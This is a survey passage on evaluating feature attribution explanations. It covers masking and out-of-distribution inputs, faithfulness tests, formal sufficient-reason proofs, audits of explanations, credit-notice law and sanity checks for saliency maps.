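Language models have the same problem with missing features. A tester who removes a word has to replace it or close the gap, and an ordinary classifier may have seen neither kind of input in training. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal reject the usual account of why this matters. They argue that the cause of a drop in confidence is clear for any one trained network, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. If training had included such inputs, they write, "we would be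 talking about a different model".

Hase and colleagues object that a model's output on an unfamiliar input may depend on accidents, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. An attribution based on that output would not reflect what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect it to reflect. They give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special mask token, which never appeared in the training data. If the model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative and gives the mask token 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45. Another training run might give the mask token 0.90, and the importance would be 0.05, although both runs learned the same thing about "awful".

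Counterfactual Training adds a second copy of each text to the training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the tester's choice of filler for those words then made little difference.

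Before this training, the choice of filler mattered a lot. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from texts given to BERT and RoBERTa, judging each by the model's accuracy. The two best were replacing the words with the mask token and setting the model's attention to skip them. Averaging over plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse. A realistic word can lower accuracy even though it keeps the text natural, because it can change what the sentence means, as when "great" replaces "awful" and the prediction should change.

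Attributions often scored worse after Counterfactual Training. One simple method tries random selections of words and keeps the best. Its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and its sufficiency gap rose from −1.5 to 15.4 on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues explain that an ordinary model behaves erratically on fragments of text, so a search can easily find a fragment that pushes its confidence close to 0 or 1. A good score on either measure can therefore result from a fragile model, and a developer who compares two models by these scores may choose the wrong one.

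Random search was also hard to beat. Hase and colleagues generally limited each method to 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, and random search had a better sufficiency gap than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently did better than random search. Their method starts from ten random selections, makes small changes to each, and keeps a change only if it improves the score.

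### Models built for measuring faithfulness

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) developed this into a procedure for removing any share of the words. RoBERTa is a natural starting point because its pretraining already hides some words, typically about 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model to a task, hides no words, so the model may forget how to handle hidden words. During fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues leave half of each batch intact and mask words in the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. Guide Labs hides tokens earlier, during pretraining.

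On 16 datasets, the altered fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary performance, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes trained unstably on two artificial reasoning tasks. Madsen and colleagues also tested models with every word masked, which left only the length of the text as information. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with the altered fine-tuning met this baseline, but those with ordinary fine-tuning fell below it.

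A model that handles random masks well may still fail on the masks an attribution produces, which remove the most important words first. Madsen and colleagues therefore test whether texts masked this way are out of distribution for the model. They record the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then check how extreme the values are for each text masked according to an attribution. A statistical procedure combines the results into one p-value, and a low value is evidence that the masked texts are out of distribution. Texts given to the retrained models consistently passed, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Madsen and colleagues attribute those failures to having too few fully masked texts in the validation data. They acknowledge that passing the test does not prove an input is in distribution.

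They then measure faithfulness by masking the words that an attribution ranks highest, such as the top 10%. They recompute the attribution on the remaining text, mask another 10%, and continue until all the words are masked. Recomputing matters when words are redundant. In the network that recognises a hospital by either of two marks, occlusion gives both marks a score of 0 at first, but once one is removed, the other gets the full score. An attribution counts as faithful if the model's performance falls faster than it does with random masking. The faithfulness score is the area between the two performance curves.

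On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the plain gradient scored 12.2%. Integrated Gradients scored 31.8%, masking one word at a time scored 51.6%, and a direct search for the most damaging order of masking scored 56.4%. The gradient multiplied by the input scored −3.7%, worse than chance.

The plain gradient is at a disadvantage here because it does not distinguish words that support the prediction from those that oppose it. The other methods make it possible to remove just the supporting words, which pushes the model towards the opposite answer. The direct search optimises the same quantity that the test measures, so its high score is weak evidence by itself. It does show that a good explanation under this measure can be found with a practical amount of computation, which is why Madsen and colleagues call their models "indirectly" inherently explainable.

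Madsen and colleagues also claim that the altered fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but the evidence for this is weaker. They did not measure faithfulness in models with ordinary fine-tuning because they consider the measure invalid there. Instead, they compared their results with those of an older procedure, which masks the supposedly important words and trains a new model after every step. On SST2, the plain gradient scored 40.4% of the theoretical optimum with their procedure and 26.1% with the older one. But the models differ, and the researchers call the comparison imperfect.

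The different-model problem is also severe in the older procedure, because every step tests a newly trained model. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by training once and deploying the same model they test. Developers must choose this method before they fine-tune, so it cannot help with a model already in use.

### Correcting the outputs instead of the network

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, ask whether retraining is necessary. In one example, a network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking shifts the predictions towards "healthy". Sridhar and colleagues argue that a simple correction of the outputs can remove much of this shift. They distinguish this problem from the one in a 2025 paper by Decker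 and colleagues, which addressed models' confidence on altered inputs.

Their method, MCal, leaves the network frozen. It takes the raw class scores $z$ that the network computes for a masked input and replaces them with

$$R(z)=Wz+b.$$

MCal chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected scores for the masked input predict the class the network assigned to the complete input. With two classes, this requires fitting six numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Because the shift depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

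They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, and report that it often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning on masked inputs did. It also improved the sufficiency gap of LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans, without lowering the classifier's accuracy. Some models, including the tree-based XGBoost, have built-in support for missing features, but using XGBoost's support made the bias worse on two of the datasets.

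The measure of bias is weak because it compares only how often the network predicts each class with and without masking, not which inputs get which prediction. Suppose half of a set of scans show a tumour and the network classifies them all correctly. If masking reverses its prediction on half the scans with tumours and half the scans without, it still predicts "tumour" half the time, so the measured bias is zero. But half the predictions have changed, and removal tests on those scans would be badly misleading. The improvements in accuracy and sufficiency are therefore better evidence for MCal than the reduction in bias.

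The correction also uses only the class scores, so if a masked tumour and a masked healthy brain produce identical scores, no choice of $W$ and $b$ can separate them. Sridhar and colleagues accept that the bias may be harder to correct this way in some kinds of model.

The objection that the attribution explains a different model is weaker for MCal than for DiET, because the network processes the pixels exactly as before. It still applies, since the attribution describes the network together with the correction. LIME and SHAP compare outputs for masks of many sizes. When each masking rate has its own correction, part of the difference between two outputs may come from using different corrections.

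A tester can fit MCal without the network's weights, which retraining would require. The tester still needs class scores for many complete and masked inputs, which some companies that sell access to a model do not provide.

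## Proofs and outside audits of attributions

A removal test on a retrained network is fairer than one on the original, but it still averages over the filler values the tester chose. Some researchers think this is too weak where a wrong explanation could hurt someone, and they ask for a guarantee instead. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) describe a skin-disease model whose explanation includes only the lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias. A tester who samples a few hundred altered records might never notice this, but an attempt to prove that the lesions alone determine the diagnosis would fail.

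### Features that settle the prediction

The usual guarantee is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. Write $x_S$ for the values that the input $x$ has on the features in $S$, and $z$ for values of all the other features. Then $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction $f(x)$ if

$$f(x_S,z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

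Unlike the averaged measures in earlier sections, this definition allows no exceptions.

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with three tests. The tree first rejects any applicant with a bankruptcy on record. It then approves any remaining applicant whose income is at least 30,000. Among those who earn less, it rejects only applicants whose debts exceed 10,000. One applicant has a bankruptcy, a low income and high debts.

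The bankruptcy is a sufficient reason for this rejection because the tree rejects everyone who has one. Low income and high debts together are another sufficient reason. The tree rejects any applicant with both, at the first test if they have a bankruptcy and at the last test if they don't. But it rejected this applicant at the first test, so it never checked their income or debts. A sufficient reason therefore guarantees the model's output but need not describe the steps the model took.

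It also doesn't tell the applicant what to change. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a paper from 2026, pairs sufficient reasons with contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that change the prediction when modified. Clearing the bankruptcy would leave this applicant rejected, because income and debts together are enough for a rejection. The smallest contrastive reasons are the bankruptcy plus either income or debts. For the network that recognises a hospital by either of two marks, the only contrastive reason is both marks together.

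The whole input is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones. A reason is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Both of the applicant's reasons are minimal, but the bankruptcy is the smallest. The difference between minimal and smallest matters a great deal for computation.

### How hard the question is for each type of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions. It considers models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. In the table, "efficient" means the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

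| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | efficient | efficient | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | efficient | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can changing at most $k$ features flip the prediction? | efficient | efficient | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

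A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network, made of layers in which every unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.

A proposed reason can be checked on a tree by following every branch that the fixed values allow and seeing whether all the leaves reached give the same prediction. For a linear classifier, the check sets each free feature to the value that moves the score furthest toward the opposite prediction, then sees whether the prediction changes. Take the score $3x_1+2x_2+x_3-2.5$, where each feature is 0 or 1 and a score of zero or more means "yes", and the input (1, 1, 1). Here $x_1$ is a sufficient reason because the score can't fall below 0.5 when $x_1$ is fixed, but $x_2$ is not, because the score can fall to −0.5 when only $x_2$ is fixed. The check doesn't need to search combinations of values, because each feature's worst value doesn't depend on the others.

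Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because, when the set is not a sufficient reason, some setting of the features outside the set changes the prediction, and anyone given that setting can confirm this by running the network. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that a set is a sufficient reason that works for every network. "Complete" means that an efficient method for this problem would give an efficient method for every problem in coNP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

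Trying every possibility quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. Twenty free yes-or-no features have about a million combinations. A hundred have about $10^{30}$, which would take a computer testing a billion per second some 40 trillion years. Sampling can find a counterexample, but a million samples without one cannot rule one out among the remaining combinations. Barceló and colleagues explain the difficulty by building logic gates out of network units, so that a network can compute any logical formula. Checking whether a prediction is guaranteed is therefore at least as hard as checking whether an arbitrary formula is always true.

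Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. Redundant tests are easy to strip from a tree's path, as noted earlier, but stripping them one at a time only guarantees a minimal reason, meaning one from which no further feature can be dropped. Finding the smallest requires comparing it with reasons that may share no features with it. In the bank's tree, someone who drops the bankruptcy first is left with income and debts and never finds the one-feature reason. The problem is harder still for neural networks, where an NP-type search would remain even with a machine that solved every NP problem instantly.

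These are all worst-case results. A tree small enough for a person to read is usually small enough to search completely, and a particular neural network may be far easier to analyze than the worst one. Barceló and colleagues treat low complexity as a formal stand-in for interpretability but don't claim it is the right definition. In their table, neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, because each is easier for at least one question.

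### Proofs for neural networks

João Marques-Silva and colleagues used logic solvers to prove sufficient reasons for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Their early work on neural networks handled networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that told two handwritten digits apart. Researchers including Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz, and the VeriX group, made larger networks feasible by using verifiers, programs originally developed to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's output.

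Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we knew which units output zero, the network would reduce to a linear function and the check would be easy. But 30 units whose state is unknown allow about a billion combinations, so a verifier starts by calculating limits on the values each unit can take.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) work through a small example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. They test the claim that the second and third features of the input (0, 1, 1) determine the prediction, so they fix those two and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden unit with weights 2, 2 and 1 must then lie between 3 and 5. Propagating such ranges to the output gives the winning class a score between 46 and 55 and its rival a score between 15 and 22. These ranges do not overlap, so the prediction does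 not change for any value of the first feature between 0 and 1. If they had overlapped, the result would have been inconclusive, and the verifier would have had to split the problem into smaller cases.

VeriX turns this into a search for an explanation:

1. Rank the pixels from least to most influential, by changing each one alone.
2. Take the next pixel and ask the verifier whether the prediction can change if this pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary together, while the rest stay fixed.
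3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, free the pixel. Otherwise, keep the pixel in the explanation.
4. Continue until every pixel has had its turn.

When the verifier finds that the prediction can change, it also supplies an altered image that changes it. Each pixel in the explanation therefore comes with an example showing why it was included, unless the verifier timed out. For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes dark background pixels because turning them white could make the digit a 0 or a 3.

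The result is a minimal reason, but not necessarily the smallest one. Processing the pixels of digit images in random order gave explanations averaging 294 of the 784 pixels, compared with 181 for the ranked order.

VeriX also limits how much a freed pixel can change. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues set the limit at 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. Some verifiers are faster because they only calculate ranges of possible values. If the result is inconclusive, VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation, which is then still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

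| Method | Images | Mean time per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, full verifier | digits | 175 seconds | sufficient and minimal |
| VeriX, full verifier | traffic signs | 14 minutes | sufficient and minimal |
| VeriX, ranges only | digits, network with 50,960 ReLU units | 31 minutes | sufficient |
| VeriX, ranges only | traffic signs, network with 106,416 ReLU units | 2.4 hours | sufficient |
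| Bassan and colleagues | digits | 122 seconds | sufficient and minimal |
| Bassan and colleagues | small colour photographs | 20 minutes | sufficient and minimal |
| Bassan and colleagues | traffic signs | 2.8 hours | sufficient and minimal |

The two groups used different networks and settings, so their times indicate the rough scale of the computation but can't be used to rank the methods. The largest images here measure 32 by 32 pixels, and a chest X-ray has many times more pixels. VeriX calls the verifier once per pixel, so a larger image requires more calls, and each call is harder.

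Bassan and colleagues save time by proving as much as possible on a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the error this introduces, so anything they prove for the small network also holds for the original. If a proof attempt on the small network is inconclusive, they split some of the merged units and try again. This cut the average time by 36% to 56% compared with running the same search on the full network. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, a 2024 successor to VeriX, also reports smaller explanations and shorter times. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that state-of-the-art models are still a problem for verifiers.

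Even at this scale, the proofs are useful for checking faster methods. Anchors, for example, uses sampling to look for features that almost guarantee a prediction, and takes about a second. Bassan and colleagues checked its selections with a verifier and found that 25% were sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for the colour photographs. Another sampling method, SIS, did worse on all three, and on digits it was slower than the proof.

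### What a proof leaves open

A weakness of these proofs is that they depend on the limit set on how much the freed pixels may change. Suppose the pneumonia network relies entirely on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. If pixels may change by only 5%, no permitted change removes the token, and the prediction may stay the same. The proven explanation would then be correct but empty, and an auditor would learn nothing about the token. Wu and colleagues found this with an image of a handwritten 0, in which every pixel became irrelevant at a limit of 1%. They suggest showing how the explanation changes with the limit, so that users can choose the value that suits their purpose.

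Removing the limit creates the opposite problem, because the proof must then cover every possible combination of values for the unselected pixels, including meaningless noise. An earlier section described a network that ignores the sky in all real photographs but reacts to a sky darker than any in the data. An unrestricted sufficient reason might still have to include the sky to rule out those dark images. The objection that an unfamiliar filler distorted the test does not apply, because the claim is explicitly about all inputs, but that may not be the claim anyone wanted to check.

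A compromise is to accept some exceptions and measure how common they are. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They start from an input in which only the selected features are visible, restore up to $r$ of the hidden ones at random, and estimate how often the prediction stays the same. The sample size for such an estimate comes from a standard inequality. To be within $\epsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

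$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

random restorations. With both tolerances at 0.1, that is 150 runs of the model, however large the model is and without access to its weights. Earlier work had proved that no restoration of up to $r$ features changes the prediction, but only for classifiers that average their output over many randomly masked copies of the input, which can cost accuracy.

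A high rate can still hide an important exception. Suppose an attribution for the pneumonia network selects a patch of lung and hides 20 other regions, of which only the one with the token would reverse the prediction if restored. With $r=1$, the prediction survives about 95% of the restorations. A hospital might be satisfied with that figure, even though the other 5% comes from the shortcut it was looking for. A sufficient reason rules out such exceptions if they fall within its limit on changes. The probabilistic guarantee also starts from a mostly hidden image, so it again depends on the filler used for the hidden regions.

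### When the auditor cannot see the model

The checks so far assume that the person checking has the model or can at least run it at will, but a rejected job applicant has only one decision and one explanation. Providers can produce misleading attributions and may have commercial reasons to do so. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether many such people could expose a false explanation by pooling their decisions and explanations.

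Their auditor sees $n$ cases drawn at random from the population, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the case $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model inside it. For instance, a company might tell an applicant that it rejects everybody with less than two years' experience and no degree. The local loss is the share of the people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

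$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of cases. The auditor picks a threshold $\gamma$ for an acceptable loss and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

If ten of the pooled applicants fall in the region and the company hired two of them, the local loss is probably around 0.2. If nobody else falls in the region, there is nothing to compare the explanation with. The important quantity is therefore the locality $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region that the explanations use:

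$$\lambda=\inf_x\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[x'\in R_x\big].$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the tolerance on the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimated share of bad explanations. On the positive side, there is an auditing procedure that succeeds with about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

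cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With regions that each hold at least a tenth of the population, a threshold of 0.2 and both tolerances at 0.1, this comes to about 25,000. On the negative side, for any auditor there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. With no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

cases, where $\epsilon$ is the larger tolerance and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third.

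Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how small the regions can be with an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. The model outputs one class on the inner and outer spheres and the other class on the middle one. A point on the outer sphere is explained with a linear rule that applies inside a ball. If the ball holds more than $3^{1-d}$ of the data, the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in it, because the spheres curve away from the rule's flat boundary. With 10 features, that limit is one case in about 20,000, and with 30 features it is one in 69 trillion. For regions as small as one in 69 trillion and tolerances of 0.01, the constants in their proof imply that 2 billion cases would not be enough.

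The spheres are artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure the locality of real explanations. They argue that locality must be tiny for images, since a saliency map for one photograph gives almost no information about any other natural photograph. They think Anchors can be audited on tables with few columns. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which come with no region or rule. An explanation that passes the audit could still mislead in another way.

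The auditor in this framework also can't choose the cases. A regulator that could submit invented applicants could place thousands of them inside a single region, and the lower bound would no longer apply. Invented cases would have to resemble real ones, which is fairly easy for a short application form but much harder for an X-ray. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot guarantee trust without access to the model, and that an auditor will need more access.

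In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who chooses the queries and uses explanations to audit the model. The auditor wants to know whether a feature such as a postcode ever affects a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions, about 300 random pairs will include at least one of them with 95% probability.

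An explanation can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the model is linear and the company returns, for each query, the most similar applicant who would get the opposite decision. The shortest path across a linear boundary runs in the direction of the model's weights, so if both applicants have the same postcode, its weight is zero. One query is therefore enough to tell whether the model uses the postcode. In the worst case, anchors may not reduce the number of queries at all, although they did in experiments. For a decision tree that returns the path to each decision, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes. Yadav and colleagues assume in these results that the auditor knows the type of model and that the company answers truthfully.

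### Proving that the computation was honest

Cryptography can replace part of that trust. In *ExpProof* (2025), Yadav, Laufer and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the weights but prevents the company from swapping them later. With each decision, it sends a proof that the committed model produced the prediction and that a version of LIME, run on the same model, produced the explanation. The customer can check the proof without seeing the model.

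This rules out an invented explanation, and it stops a company from showing one model to customers and another to the regulator. It does not show that the explanation is faithful. For the network with two hospital marks, a cryptographic proof would certify that the company had calculated LIME's scores correctly, but LIME's linear approximation would still have the same error. Somebody must also decide which filler and weighting the proof should enforce.

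### The reasons for a refused loan

Since 1976, United States law has generally required a lender that refuses a credit application or worsens the terms of an existing account to send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

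The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It also cautioned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. A 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation but kept the notice requirement. Lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but they no longer have official guidance on how to meet this duty with post hoc methods.

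Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the rejected applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the rejection notice names the factors with the largest shares.

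The choice of reference can change which reasons come first. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit used and fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% and has 4 years of history. Relative to an excellent customer who uses 10% and has 20 years, credit use contributes 2.5 and history 3.2, so the notice lists the short history first. Relative to someone who only just qualified, with 30% and 5 years, credit use contributes 1.5 and history 0.2, so the notice lists credit use first.

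Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to use a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice must explain why the lender refused the application, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulator's example methods also compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers illustrated the procedure with a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

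They find no equally clear answer for factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, only in combination. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each of the two joint factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

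Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. The bank's tree from the start of this section rejects the applicant with a bankruptcy, a low income and high debts, and no single correction changes that, so all three factors would score zero. Shapley values, measured against an applicant with none of the three problems, give the bankruptcy 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. A notice with one reason would name the bankruptcy, which is the only thing the tree tested. But if the bankruptcy was a recording error and the applicant had it removed, the bank would still refuse the loan. "Low income and high debts" is a provable sufficient reason and would have been a useful warning, but the tree never tested either one for this applicant, so a lender could hardly describe them as the factors it actually considered.

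## Do post hoc attributions find the right features when these are known?

The reasons on a loan notice can change with the reference profile even when the lender calculates everything correctly. Worse, the method may name features the model never used. Nobody can tell how often this happens in an ordinary trained network, because the features it uses aren't known. Researchers have therefore tested popular methods on models and datasets built so that at least part of the answer is known. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used image and text classifiers that are small by today's standards, but some of the failures follow from the mathematics of the methods and don't depend on the model's age.

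### One score for opposite behaviours

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the reference data:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

An attribution method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and a baseline output. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich model classes such as neural networks, inferring a model's behaviour from the scores of such methods may be no better than random guessing.

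An example with one feature shows why. The reference value is 0, the patient's value is 0.5, and a doctor wants to know whether a slightly higher value would raise the predicted risk. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $1.5x$ up to $x=0.4$ and $1-x$ after that. Both output 0 at the reference and 0.5 for the patient, so a complete method has to give the feature a score of 0.5 in both. But increasing $x$ to 0.6 raises model A's output to 0.6 and lowers model B's to 0.4.

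Any rule for turning the score into an answer must treat the two models alike. If the rule gives "higher" with probability $p$, it is correct for A with probability $p$ and for B with probability $1-p$, so it does no better than a random guess that ignores the model. Adding more features doesn't help, because in an additive model SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature from its own curve alone. If the reference is a whole dataset, one can bend the curve elsewhere to keep the average output the same.

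The result also applies to searching for spurious features. If a feature's curve rises and then returns to 0 at the patient's value, the feature gets a score of 0 even though the model depends on it.

This is a worst-case theorem. The proof chooses a curve that bends at exactly the point the doctor is examining, and trained networks may rarely do that. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which has the right sign for both models in the example but could mislead over a longer step. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP satisfies both requirements, but the doctor learns very little from the fact that it does.

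Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task and then querying the model directly, which here means running it at 0.6. They report that repeated evaluations like this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The FAX system from an earlier section automates the idea by testing each claim on the model. Kim and colleagues derived predictions from FAX's explanations of why a game-playing agent acted as it did. These predictions were right 54% of the time, compared with 31% for a dashboard of raw tool output and 13% for FAX without the tests.

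Someone who accepts all this may still want attributions. Querying works well once somebody has a question, but an X-ray has thousands of pixels and far more combinations of pixels, and a heat map may help people choose which ones to try. The experiments below test whether heat maps highlight the right ones.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a different theorem, about features that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two hospital marks almost always appear together. Some equally accurate networks will rely more on the first mark and others more on the second, so a faithful ranking must differ between them. This means that no ranking that orders every pair of features can be both faithful and stable, where stable means the same for all the networks. A computer has checked the proof, so it is very probably sound. But the theorem is about rankings that should stay the same after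 retraining. A hospital asking about the one network it has installed doesn't need stability, and a faithful ranking of that network's features may well exist.

### Networks with random weights

The easiest experiment tests only whether an attribution depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, layer by layer from the output down. A saliency map that explains what the network learned should change as the weights are randomised.

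The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised layers of the network. Those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not, whichever layers were randomised. With Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original almost at once, but their sizes stayed similar. A person could still make out the bird from the photograph in these maps, because multiplying by the pixel values imprints the picture on them regardless of the network's weights.

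In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised them, with over 95% accuracy on the training images. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits. Its guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of each digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken its Integrated Gradients maps for genuine ones. The researchers also found that the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no model, looks very similar to some saliency maps.

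A method that fails the check can't help debug the network on those images, because it would give the same map for a network that had learned nothing. Passing proves much less, since a method that used the weights only to generate random noise would also pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes modified versions of two methods whose maps no longer show the bird when the weights are random. This fixes one defect but isn't evidence that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

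Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend guided backpropagation. They point out that the images in the original experiment usually show only the labeled object. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, so its map could match the trained network's map even if the method works perfectly.

They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to recognise the addition and another to recognise the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one photograph determining the label. In the examples they print, guided backpropagation highlights the object the network needed, and the map differs visibly from that of a random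 network.

This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But on ordinary photographs the maps still barely change, so a user still can't tell a trained network from an untrained one. The reply also relies on looking at example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Yona and Greenfeld think the check may be too weak to choose between methods, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass their version of it. The check remains in use, and *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation tools, lists it as a well-known way to measure fidelity.

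### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the pixels a method ranks highest in each image, train a new network on what is left, and measure how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with deleted pixels, such images are no longer out of distribution. Hooker and colleagues reported that several popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, was among the exceptions.

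ROAR can give a correct attribution a poor score. Suppose two hospital marks always agree and the original network uses only the first. The correct attribution selects the first mark. When that mark is deleted and a new network is trained, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR measures whether the selected pixels hold information that the others lack. This is a property of the dataset, so it doesn't establish whether the original network used those pixels.

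Retraining can also leak the class label through the shape of the deleted region. If a method accurately picks out the camel in every photograph of a camel, deleting those pixels leaves a camel-shaped hole that the new network can recognise. A more accurate method leaves a clearer hole. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Rong and colleagues that identified this leak, and proposes a corrected test.

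F-Fidelity fine-tunes one copy of the network on images with random parts removed, so the masks contain no information about any attribution method. The tester then removes a random subset of the features that a method ranks highest, and never removes more of the image than the fine-tuning did. This keeps the altered images close to those used in fine-tuning, and the same copy can be used to test every method.

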